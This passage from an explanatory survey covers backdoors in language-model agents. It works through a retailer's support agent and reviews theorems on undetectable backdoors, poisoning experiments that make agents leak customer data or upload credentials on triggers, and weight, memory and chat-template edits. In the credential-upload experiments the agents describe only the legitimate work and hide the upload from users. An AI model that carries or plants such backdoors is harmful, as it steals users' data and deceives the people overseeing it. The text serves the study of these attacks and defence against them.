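With *q* = 1/100,000 and *n* = 10,000, the chance of missing the trigger is about 90 per cent. The retailer could run the support agent on 10,000 old tickets, see nothing wrong, and have learned very little about whether the agent has a trigger that rare. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5 per cent would take about 3/*q* tickets, or 300,000.

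Even that figure holds only if the agent misbehaves every time it sees the trigger and the tester always notices. If only half of the trigger's appearances lead to a leak that the tester notices, the retailer needs twice as many tickets.

The formula also depends on how often the trigger appears in the test. An attacker can choose a trigger that rarely appears in tests and then put it in every ticket they file. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model and tries it on a sample of ordinary applications. Such spot checks measure average accuracy well but miss wrong answers on inputs that almost never occur by chance.

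Guessing at triggers is better than random sampling if the trigger is simple. At ten runs a second, with one candidate per run, a tester could try every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary in about an hour and a half, but trying every ordered pair would take about eight years. A trigger that depends on a combination of topic, tool and memory contents is even harder to guess.

If the trigger is a future date, *q* is zero and an ordinary test will miss it, however large *n* is. The agent usually learns the date from its context, so a tester can give it a false one, and trying every date in a ten-year period would take fewer than 4,000 runs. This works only if the tester thinks to do it and the date alone is enough to activate the backdoor. If the trigger is news of an event that hasn't happened yet, the tester doesn't know what news to fake.

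Ordinary software tests have the same weakness, and the Orion backdoor got through whatever tests SolarWinds ran. But a software tester can read the code instead of guessing what might trigger a backdoor.

### The theory of undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some models no practical inspector can do better than random tests, provided certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their results concern classifiers, which assign a label such as "approve" or "reject" to an input. The attacker trains a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite label. In the loan example, this might mean changing the last digits of the amount requested.

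"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key. The paper's two main constructions assume different things about what the inspector can see.

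The first construction works for any classifier. The attacker adds a component that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature, and overrides the normal label if the signature is valid. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree, even with access to both. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

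This construction hides the backdoor only from an inspector who submits inputs and looks at the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added component from someone who reads the weights. That person still couldn't produce a trigger, but might well notice that the model contains a signature checker and refuse to use the model.

The second construction does hide the backdoor from an inspector with all the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. One version uses networks of the form

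$$
h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)
$$

Here *x* is the input and the sign of the sum is the label. The training procedure picks the numbers *g* and *b* at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the output weights *w*. The attacker follows this procedure on the customer's own data, except that the random *g* are drawn to contain a faint pattern along a secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts the phase of every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each term and so flips the label.

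To spot the pattern, an inspector would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The inspector has no original model to compare with in this case, and has to distinguish the backdoored network from clean ones that the same procedure would produce with untampered random numbers.

Unlike the first backdoor, the second exposes its key to anyone who sees one altered input next to its original. They can subtract the two to recover the key, then use it on any other input. The larger limitation is that widely used networks are trained in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

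Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend the idea to standard image classifiers that somebody has already trained. Their attack leaves most of the network alone and changes some columns of weights in its final layers. For a column *w*, the new value is

$$
\tilde w = w+\eta+\xi s
$$

where *η* is random noise, *s* is a secret direction that involves only a few of the column's entries, and *ξ* is a random strength. The trigger is a faint change to the image that produces a signal along the secret direction, and the altered layers carry this signal through to the label that the attacker wants.

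The proof compares this model with a clean one that has the noise but no secret direction, *w* + *η*. Telling the two apart amounts to sparse PCA detection, the known problem of deciding whether a set of random vectors varies slightly more along some hidden direction. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can do this when the extra variation is small enough. The proof also assumes that the original classifier is confident about nearly all its answers, so the noise rarely changes them.

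Choudhary and colleagues assume the inspector knows the original weights, and show that this doesn't help to separate noise from noise plus a backdoor. The inspector would see at once that the file differs from the original, but Choudhary and colleagues count rejecting the noisy clean model as a false alarm, because it behaves like the original. In practice that false alarm may do no harm, since few honest vendors would have a reason to add random noise to part of a finished model, and a buyer who has the original could use it instead. The result is more worrying where the buyer doesn't have the original, or where honest changes to the weights would look much like the noise.

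Choudhary and colleagues also tested the attack on nine combinations of network and image dataset. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, it succeeded on 93.5 to 99.6 per cent of images with the trigger. On a traffic-sign dataset, average success rates were 61 to 75 per cent. Accuracy on normal images fell by less than 1.5 percentage points in the newest type of network, a vision transformer, but by as much as 9.1 points in another, a drop that a careful buyer might notice.

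The researchers then ran three existing detectors and, for each one, subtracted the share of clean models it flagged from the share of backdoored models it flagged. The difference averaged 0.12, where 1 is perfect detection and 0 is no better than guessing. One detector reached 0.50 in two of the nine settings, but each setting had only ten pairs of models. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies as the layers grow ever wider and gives no figure for a network of a particular size.

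### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) presents a more recent theorem that favours the defender when a backdoor enters through poisoned training examples. The attacker supplies examples with and without the trigger, and training produces a model that tells the two apart on new inputs. Training therefore learns the trigger rule from examples, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn this way. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and recover the rule.

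Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of secret rule about lists of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on the number at one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied it to new lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent. The hard rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides' models stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy on this rule, which is chance level. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples without learning to apply the rule to new lists.

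The defender's need for labelled examples is a serious restriction, because the retailer has none before the first incident. Kaneko also distinguishes recovering a trigger rule from discovering that a backdoor exists. The result is more useful after a leak, when the retailer's logs might contain enough triggered tickets to learn the rule and filter for it. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. It applies to a vendor deceived by a supplier of poisoned traces, but a malicious vendor can use one of these excluded methods instead.

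### Why the theorems don't settle the case of agents

The constructions that hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights apply to simple random networks and image classifiers. An attacker can adjust an image by tiny amounts until it produces the internal signal that activates the backdoor. Words can't be adjusted so finely, and Choudhary and colleagues say it is an open question whether their kind of trigger exists for language. An agent's backdoor also has to produce a well-formed tool call, perhaps after several steps, while a classifier's backdoor only has to change one label.

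Choudhary and colleagues mention earlier work by Kalavasis and others that extends undetectable backdoors to language models. The method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its workings stay hidden, which still requires far too much computation to be practical. Undetectable backdoors in language models therefore seem possible in principle, but nobody has shown that an attacker could plant one in a working agent.

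Goldwasser and colleagues' query-only result is perhaps the closest to a situation companies already face. A retailer that reaches its support agent through the vendor's servers can only send inputs and read outputs, so it couldn't inspect the weights for an added component, even an obvious one. The theorem is about classifiers, but the same obstacle applies to any model that checks for a secret signature before it misbehaves. The retailer could still see the tool calls if it ran the harness on its own systems.

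## Experiments that implant backdoors through fine-tuning

The theorems do not show how hard it is to put a backdoor into a working agent, but several research teams have done it in the laboratory. They mostly used the same kind of fine-tuning an honest vendor would use and added some poisoned examples to the training data.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning is enough

When a vendor fine-tunes a model on traces, the training program shows the model the context at each step and checks how much probability it gave to the recorded action. The loss is a number that grows as that probability falls, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, describe the training set of a backdoored model as a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, with the loss added up over both. For a language model this gives

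$$
L(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{clean}}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\sum_{(x',y')\,\in\,\text{poisoned}}\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')
$$

Here *x* is a normal context and *y* is the correct action, and *x′* is a context with the trigger and *y′* is the action the attacker wants.

Suppose the support vendor has 4,000 clean traces and 200 poisoned ones, which match except that the poisoned ones contain the trigger followed by a leak. A model that ignores the trigger has to give the leak the same probability in both cases, and its loss is lowest when that probability is 200/4,200, or about 4.8 per cent. At the step where the poisoned traces leak and the clean ones don't, the loss is then about 3.04 for each poisoned trace and 0.05 for each clean one, or about 804 in total. A model that leaks only when it sees the trigger can bring this close to zero, so training pushes the weights towards that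 conditional rule. The same calculation applies to any other useful cue, such as the word "refund" in a ticket that should lead to a refund.

Normal tickets do little to correct the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger, so they carry no information about how the agent should respond to it. Boisvert and colleagues found that rewarding completed tasks doesn't help either, because the agent can perform the hidden action and still finish the task.

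Clean training examples weaken a backdoor if they happen to contain the trigger. Wen and colleagues tested this on text classifiers, using input length as the trigger. With 20 clean examples of exactly the trigger length, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time, and with 100 it succeeded 78 per cent of the time. When the trigger was any input above a certain length, the attack still succeeded 95 per cent of the time with 100 clean examples above that length.

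### The first agent backdoors

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) believed their paper, *BadAgent*, was the first to study backdoors in language-model agents. They implanted backdoors by fine-tuning three open models, with about 6 to 13 billion parameters, on three kinds of task: running commands on a computer, navigating websites and shopping online. When the trigger appeared, the agent downloaded a malicious program, clicked a hidden button or bought a product chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time for every combination of model, task and training method, and the agents never performed the attacker's action in tests without the trigger.

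The experiments used no more than 500 poisoned examples, but these made up half of the training data. A malicious provider can choose any mixture, but someone selling traces to an honest vendor would rarely supply half of them. When poisoned examples made up 20 per cent of the data, one training method still gave over 90 per cent attack success in web navigation, but only 35 per cent on the computer-command task.

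In the same year, Yang and colleagues classified agent backdoors by where the trigger appears. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) summarises their categories as query-level, observation-level and thought-level triggers. For the support agent, a query-level trigger would be in the customer's ticket, so the attacker has to be able to file one. An observation-level trigger would be in something a tool returns, such as a courier's tracking page, so the attacker needs some control over what the agent reads. A thought-level trigger would be in the reasoning the model writes between steps, and may need no message from the attacker.

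*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Yang and colleagues also changed an agent's intermediate actions without changing its final answer. A retailer that read only the agent's replies to customers would miss this kind of backdoor.

### Poisoned traces in a shop and on the web

The experiments by Boisvert and colleagues come closest to the support agent because one of their two benchmarks, τ-Bench, simulates customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must verify the customer's identity, look up orders, and change or return them within the shop's rules. In the other benchmark, WebArena, the agent carries out tasks on working copies of websites.

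For the shop, the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter teacher model ten times on each of 500 training tasks and kept about 4,000 successful traces. They then added poisoned traces in which the trigger appeared in a tool's result and the agent immediately sent the customer's details to an outside server before continuing the task. For the web, they started with about 45,000 recorded steps and made poisoned copies of some, in which the page contained a hidden trigger and the agent responded by sending the user's goal to an outside server.

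In one study, researchers fine-tuned models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and tested them on 115 new shop tasks and 165 web tasks. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the right tool with the attacker's address and sent the data.

In the shop, 40 poisoned traces had no effect and 80 gave an attack success rate of about 1 per cent. Using 100, equal to 2.5 per cent of the number of clean traces, raised the rate to 97 per cent. The web agent needed more poisoned samples. The smallest number that had any effect was 225, and 454 gave a rate of 99 per cent. Task success stayed about the same as in models trained on clean data.

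Larger models were no more resistant. With 200 poisoned traces, attack success was 47 per cent for a shop model with 3 billion parameters and about 99.7 per cent for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Task success also rose with size, from 33 to 52 per cent, so the smallest model may have leaked less often because it was worse at learning from the traces in general.

Models learned triggers that read like ordinary text much more easily than strings of random characters. In the web setting, with 5 per cent of the data poisoned, an ordinary-text trigger had a 98 per cent attack success rate, compared with 8 per cent for a random string of the same length. Poisoning 25 per cent of the data raised the random trigger's rate to 59 per cent, but task success fell from about 22 to 11 per cent.

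The results also depended on what the attacker wanted the agent to do. In one web experiment, the triggered agent had to leave its task and go to the attacker's website instead of leaking data. The attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time, and the agent completed only 5 per cent of its tasks. A leak takes one extra call, after which the agent can continue its task, but an agent that goes to another site usually fails to complete the task, and the user may complain. In these tests, the method therefore suited backdoors that steal data quietly better than backdoors that interrupt the work.

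### Poisoning the teacher's surroundings

Boisvert and colleagues also tested environment poisoning, the indirect route that works through what a teacher agent reads.

For the shop, the researchers gave the teacher a tool that appeared to keep compliance records but returned results containing an instruction to send the customer's details to an outside server. This produced 200 poisoned traces out of 4,000. For the web, they hid similar instructions in pages that a 70-billion-parameter teacher visited. Two language-model steps then processed the web recordings. One inferred what goal the teacher seemed to be pursuing, and the other discarded recordings that made little sense. Despite this filtering, 1,242 poisoned samples remained in a training set of about 54,000.

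The trigger in these experiments was the hostile instruction itself. An agent may obey a hidden instruction without any special training, so the result might not have been a backdoor. To check, Boisvert and colleagues gave the same instruction to the student model before and after fine-tuning.

| Setting | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Shop (τ-Bench) | 17% | 100% |
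| Web (WebArena) | 41% | 91.65% |

The student was already vulnerable to prompt injection, and fine-tuning made it much more vulnerable. Some of this increase might have come from fine-tuning in general, because the web student also became far better at using its tools, including the one that leaks data. It completed only 0.6 per cent of its tasks before fine-tuning and about 16 per cent afterwards. A student trained only on the teacher's clean traces would be a better comparison.

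The attack is still useful to someone who controls a tool or web page. They can plant the hostile instruction while the vendor is collecting traces and show it again once the retailer is using the agent. Because the instruction has to appear again, the retailer has a chance of catching it.

### Triggers that nobody has to type

Wen and colleagues built backdoors that depend on the length of the input. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and need each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". These positions also give the model information about the input's length, and fine-tuning can train it to act on that information.

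Most of their tests used models that classify text, and the attacker aimed to make them give long inputs a particular label. With 90 poisoned examples, attack success averaged 91 per cent. With more poisoned data, it exceeded 96 per cent in all four main models, which had about 4 to 7 billion weights. It was similarly high in versions of one model that ranged from 270 million to 12 billion weights.

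The researchers tested what the models were responding to by giving one of them short texts with the position numbers altered to make the tokens seem further apart. Doubling the spacing raised the share of texts that got the attacker's label from 24 per cent, which is roughly how often that label is correct, to 82 per cent. Tripling it raised the share to 100 per cent. Moving every token along by the same amount had no effect, nor did adding blank filler that the model ignores. The model had learned to respond to the distances between the tokens it read rather than to their wording.

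They also tried a tool-using model, which was supposed to email the conversation to the attacker once the conversation became long enough. It did so in 1 per cent of trials with conversations under 500 tokens, 37 per cent with 500 to 700 tokens, and 75 per cent above 700. The last figure comes from only 32 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 58 and 87 per cent. The researchers counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. It is much weaker evidence than the classification results, and the figure of 90 examples shouldn't be applied to agents.

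Even so, one of the retailer's customers could set off a backdoor like this without knowing the trigger, just by writing several long messages about a complicated complaint. A trial that used only short tickets would never activate it.

Pallakonda and colleagues used the current year as the backdoor trigger. Their agents handled software tasks by running commands, and the harness included the current year in their standing instructions. The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations and made two copies of each. One copy had an earlier year and the correct command, while the other had the trigger year and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. The copies were otherwise identical, including the agent's reply to the user.

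They trained adapters for two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and tested each on 1,000 requests with the trigger year and 1,000 without it. The attack success rate was at least 99.6 per cent and the false trigger rate at most 0.6 per cent. The agents chose the correct command for 88 to 90 per cent of normal requests, about the same as models trained only on the clean copies.

None of the agents' replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers placed the same upload in the unmodified model's context, over 90 per cent of its replies mentioned it. The agents learned to describe only the legitimate work because the replies in the poisoned conversations had been written before the extra command was added. The researchers had not specifically trained the agents to omit the upload.

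*Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, suggested that hiding the attack well required an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and reinforces the better ones. In that study, average attack success rose from 98.1 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning to 99.6 per cent with the extra stage, but the test set had only about 100 conversations, so the difference amounts to one or two of them. In the larger experiments for *SilentCall*, the extra stage changed attack success by no more than 0.2 percentage points at the most predictable output setting. Its only measurable effect was fewer false triggers when the model's outputs were more random. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to be enough, which makes the attack available to people with less expertise and computing power.

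### How many poisoned examples it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

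Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. This fits the loss calculation above, since training on clean examples without the trigger does little to reduce the triggered behaviour. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned examples, and extra clean data doesn't remove those steps.

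Earlier work found that adding clean data didn't prevent a backdoor, but left open whether this also holds for agents that take harmful actions. Pallakonda and colleagues tested this with 161 training runs on the smaller of their two models, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. They counted a backdoor as installed if attack success reached 90 per cent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when almost half of the data was poisoned, and success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Adding clean data didn't prevent the backdoor here either.

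Clean data did help keep the backdoor hidden. In 31 of the 36 successful runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, the false trigger rate was 2 per cent or less. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 runs stayed that low. Many of the other models leaked on more than 10 per cent of normal requests, which at 2,000 tickets a day would mean over 200 unprompted leaks daily.

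Chance strongly affected the results near the threshold. Pallakonda and colleagues repeated one combination of clean and poisoned data four times, changing only the random numbers used in training. Attack success ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent, although the final losses were almost identical. The sharp jump between 80 and 100 traces in the shop experiment might therefore occur at a somewhat different number if someone ran the training again. A malicious provider can compensate for this randomness by training several models and publishing the one that works best, but somebody who sells poisoned traces to an honest vendor gets one attempt and may never learn whether it worked.

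| Study | What the trigger caused | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Harmful actions in three agent tasks | Up to 500, half of the data | 85–100% attack success |
| Boisvert and colleagues, shop | Leak of customer details | 100, added to about 4,000 clean traces | 97% attack success |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web | Leak of the user's goal | 454, in about 45,000 samples | 99% attack success |
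| Wen and colleagues | A chosen label for long texts | 90 | 91% attack success on average |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Upload of credentials | About 1,000 | Attack success often at least 90% |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 250 documents | Worked at every model size tested |

"Near-constant" therefore means that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given backdoor and training method doesn't grow much with the amount of clean data. The number can still differ between backdoors. Two experiments with leaking agents, for example, needed about 100 and about 1,000 poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues adjusted all of the model's weights, while Pallakonda and colleagues trained an adapter. A change of year may also be a fainter cue than an added sentence. These studies don't show which difference matters. The shop experiment also doesn't show whether the number or the percentage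 of poisoned examples matters, because the amount of clean data stayed the same throughout.

If the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned traces rather than their proportion, larger datasets make it easier for the attacker to evade random checks. An auditor who reads 500 of a vendor's traces at random should come across about 12 poisoned ones if there are 100 among 4,000. If there are 100 among 100,000, there is a 61 per cent chance of seeing none. The auditor would also have to recognise a poisoned trace, which may look like a routine task with one extra tool call.

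### Small models and chosen tasks

The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. Results up to that size give no reason to expect larger models to be safer, but the experiments didn't include the largest models that companies use through hosted services. Many of the agents also performed poorly. The 7-billion-parameter shop agent completed about 35 per cent of its tasks, so a retailer would be unlikely to buy it. The tests used so few tasks that the measured success rate was uncertain by two or three percentage points, and they could have missed a small loss of ability caused by the backdoor.

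The researchers also chose the tasks, triggers and tools, and ensured that the trigger appeared and that the agent could send data out. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one family of models with one trigger and one harmful command, in conversations that another model generated. Real tickets are messier, and some might contain the trigger by accident or confuse the agent before it acts. The retailer might also have blocked the outgoing request.

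Whether an outsider could get poisoned traces into a real vendor's dataset is a separate question. Souly and colleagues note that vendors often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack less than that of poisoning public web pages.

The experiments also provide no estimate of how often people attempt such attacks. Matsuoka makes the same point about *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which researchers deliberately built models with backdoors.

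## Experiments that alter a finished model without retraining it

The backdoors in the fine-tuning experiments came from poisoned training data. Several studies from 2026 show that access to the finished model files can be enough to plant a backdoor. A company that only compresses or repackages a model has this access, even though it never handles the training data.

### What a repackager can change

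Suppose the support vendor publishes a model without a backdoor, and the retailer wants a compressed version that runs on cheaper machines. The retailer may find one on a public hub, made by a stranger. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* reports that Hugging Face, one such hub, hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. A GGUF file contains a compressed model and its settings. Many of these files came from people other than the model's developer.

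The attacker needs write access to the checkpoint or to the files shipped with it. Anyone can alter a copy they have downloaded, so the hard part for a malicious repackager is getting a company to run the altered version. An attacker targeting a particular company needs access to the copy it stores. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* lists compromising an account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways to gain that access. Models that a company trained itself are therefore also at risk.

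### Lazarus: rewriting a few neurons

Zeng and colleagues, all at Microsoft, call their method Lazarus. It edits neurons, which are small units of calculation inside a layer of the model. The output of such a layer is a sum over its neurons:

$$
\text{output}(h)=\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(h)\,w_n
$$

Here *h* is the model's internal state at the current token, *aₙ*(*h*) is how strongly neuron *n* responds to it, and *wₙ* is a list of weights that sets what the neuron contributes. The researchers call neurons dormant if silencing them barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. In two models they silenced 128 neurons in the last layer at once, and the measured effect implies that next-token probabilities shifted by at most about 2 percentage points on average.

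Lazarus rewrites a few dormant neurons so that they activate when the trigger is present and stay almost inactive otherwise. Each neuron pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command, so a seven-token command takes about seven neurons. This limits the length of the command but not the harm it can do, because a short command can download and run a longer program.

The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, one neuron per token is enough and ordinary predictions change little. The main condition is that a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* can separate triggered contexts from ordinary ones. In their tests, simple classifiers could often separate the two.

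Researchers tested three open-weight models on recordings of programming and command-line work, along with ordinary questions. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model with 8 billion weights, they rewrote seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer. The attack success rate was 98.8 per cent when they used 23 recordings to fit the edit, and 99.7 per cent with 2,405. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to attack. Rewriting six neurons gave a success rate of 51.0 per cent with 23 recordings and 83.7 per cent with 2,393. Neither model predicted the attacker's command in any recording without the trigger.

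The third model, Gemma-4-31B-it, scored 98.7 per cent with one kind of trigger and 100 per cent with another, but the researchers measured this on data they also used to choose the edit's settings. Qwen scored 98 per cent on such data but only 83.7 per cent on the final test, so Gemma's figures may also be too high.

All these rates count commands that the model predicted, not completed intrusions. The researchers gave the model a recorded context and checked whether it predicted each token of the command, given the correct earlier tokens. The command only printed a harmless marker.

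In a separate test where the edited Nemotron model wrote its own text, the command appeared in about 99 per cent of triggered cases. For one of the two triggers, it also appeared in about 3 of the 2,169 cases where the trigger was absent (0.14 per cent). At that rate, a support agent handling 2,000 tickets a day would produce the command without the trigger about three times a day.

The harness may also reject the command. Zeng and colleagues made one edit to Qwen meant to work with several harnesses, which each expect tool calls in a different format. The edited model predicted a complete, correctly formatted call in 75 and 26 per cent of triggered recordings for two harnesses that they had used to collect the original recordings. The rate was 40 per cent for another harness, whose format was new to the model. For the harness with the 26 per cent rate, 88 of the 96 failures contained the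 right command but had a mistake in the formatting around it. Syros and colleagues would not count these as successes, because they require the harness to accept the call.

The edits had little effect on ordinary work. Qwen completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks before editing and 37 after either of two edits. A difference of four tasks could easily be chance and would be unlikely to make a retailer comparing vendors suspicious.

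Zeng and colleagues describe Lazarus as requiring no model training, which is strictly true only of a version that calculates the new weights directly. The version behind the results above also trains the edited neurons briefly. On Nemotron, the version without training disturbed ordinary predictions hundreds of times more, by the study's own measure. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

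### BadEngram: changing a model's built-in memory

Some recent models have a built-in memory, a large table of learned values. When the model reads a particular short sequence of tokens, it looks up the matching entries and mixes them into its calculations. A set of connecting weights controls how strongly these entries affect the result. This memory is part of the model, unlike the notes and documents that a harness stores.

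*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) implanted backdoors by changing only this memory system. The first test used a small model that sorts sequences of tokens into five classes. The backdoored model gave the attacker's chosen class to 96.6 per cent of inputs with the trigger and 0.1 per cent of matching inputs without it. Substituting the original memory values during the lookup cut attack success to 0.15 per cent even with the trigger present, which shows that the backdoor worked through the memory.

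They then edited Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion weights. They changed 32.8 million connecting weights, or 0.019 per cent of the total, and left the table and everything else unchanged. The backdoor was meant to make the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse.

| Set of harmful requests | Requests tested | Answered with the trigger | Answered without the trigger |
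|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 115 | 47.8% | 0.9% |
| AdvBench | 50 | 64.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers made a separate edited model for each set. With a different trigger on HarmBench, the success rate was 67.0 per cent, so the choice of trigger seems to matter a good deal. The edited model answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original.

The large experiment measured a loss of refusals and did not test tool calls, so it gives little idea of how reliably an edited support agent would leak a customer's record. It is more useful as evidence that a backdoor can be outside the main weights, where a company that compared only those weights with a trusted copy would miss it.

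Fogel and colleagues' attacker would have to alter the checkpoint of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, because the model keeps its memory weights in the same set of files as its other weights. Fogel and colleagues argue that their attacker needs less access than someone who alters the main weights, which would be true of a model whose memory is stored and updated separately. Their method is also a very restricted kind of fine-tuning, because it trains the connecting weights while holding everything else fixed.

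### Chat templates: leaving the weights alone

A repackager can also plant a backdoor without changing any weights. The chat template that comes with the model is a short program, and the software that runs the model executes it on every request.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, an earlier study by the same team, tested templates with fewer than ten added lines. If the latest message contained the trigger, the altered template put a hidden instruction ahead of the company's standing instructions, and the model usually followed it. Without the trigger, the template produced exactly the same text as the original, so the backdoor had no effect. It could activate unintentionally only if a message happened to contain the trigger.

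This resembles prompt injection, except that the hostile instruction comes from the model's own package, so a filter that checks tickets and web pages can't catch it.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with about 1 to 72 billion weights. On factual questions, accuracy averaged 90 per cent with the original template and 15 per cent with the altered template and its trigger together. The trigger or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on average. In another test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address. Models did so in 90 per cent of triggered answers when the address was in plain view, 81 per cent when it was hidden in a comment and 67 per cent when it was encoded. The address never appeared in the comparison runs.

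Results for agents varied more. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, office, messaging and travel tasks, triggered agents achieved the attacker's goal 69 per cent of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, 61 per cent with Mistral-8B and 19 per cent with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8 per cent. The researchers attribute Qwen's lower rate to its long reasoning, because it often considered only the user's task or ran out of tokens. They saw no explicit refusals, so a larger token limit might make Qwen more vulnerable.

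On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack succeeded 83 per cent of the time with Mistral-8B. GPT-OSS-20B used the attacker's tool in 34 per cent of triggered cases and in 17 per cent of cases with the original template, so the backdoor can account for only about half of the triggered rate.

The study also includes a few complete leaks. The researchers ran an unmodified web-browsing agent on a mock shop, using a model with an altered template. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials without the trigger. Four successes in four trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 40 per cent.

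A template backdoor is closer to backdoored software than to a learned backdoor because a template is plain text. Anyone who opens it can read the condition and the hidden instruction, much as Freund could read the xz build script. They can also compare the template with the one the developer published and restore the original, which removes the backdoor without changing the weights.

However, someone has to inspect the template to find the change. Hugging Face's scans for malware and unsafe files raised no warnings when the researchers uploaded several altered models, which they later removed. A difference from the official template doesn't prove an attack, since companies often customise their templates, and an attacker can disguise the added lines. But a reviewer can at least work out what each line does.

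### How these routes compare with fine-tuning

| Route | Access needed | Cost to the attacker | What changes | Trace left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling poisoned traces | A way into the vendor's training data | Making perhaps 100 to 1,000 examples, while the vendor pays for training | Often nearly all the weights, or an adapter | The examples, if the vendor kept them |
| Fine-tuning by a malicious provider | Control of training | A training run | Often nearly all the weights, or an adapter | Only what the provider chooses to keep or disclose |
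| Lazarus | Write access to the checkpoint | Recordings of the model at work and a little computation | A few neurons in one layer | Unusual weights in that layer |
| BadEngram | Write access to the memory weights | A short training run on a very large model | 0.019% of the weights | Altered memory weights |
| Chat template | Ability to alter or publish the package | Editing a text file | A few lines of text and no weights | The added lines |

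Changing a template takes the least effort of these attacks, and it may also carry over more easily from one harness to another. The hidden instruction is in ordinary language, so the model can adapt its tool call to the harness, whereas a Lazarus edit has to produce a particular sequence of tokens. However, a company that uses its own template removes a template backdoor but not one in the weights.

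Editing weights may soon require little expertise. Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the core idea of Lazarus on its own in February 2026. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked five language models to write backdoors directly into the weights of three small classifiers. GPT-6 Astra's backdoors worked in all three classifiers every time the trigger appeared. The other four models succeeded on the simplest classifier but not on the one built from a small language model. On that classifier, Astra changed 0.02 per cent of the weights, while fine-tuning on poisoned examples changed nearly all of them to achieve the same attack success.

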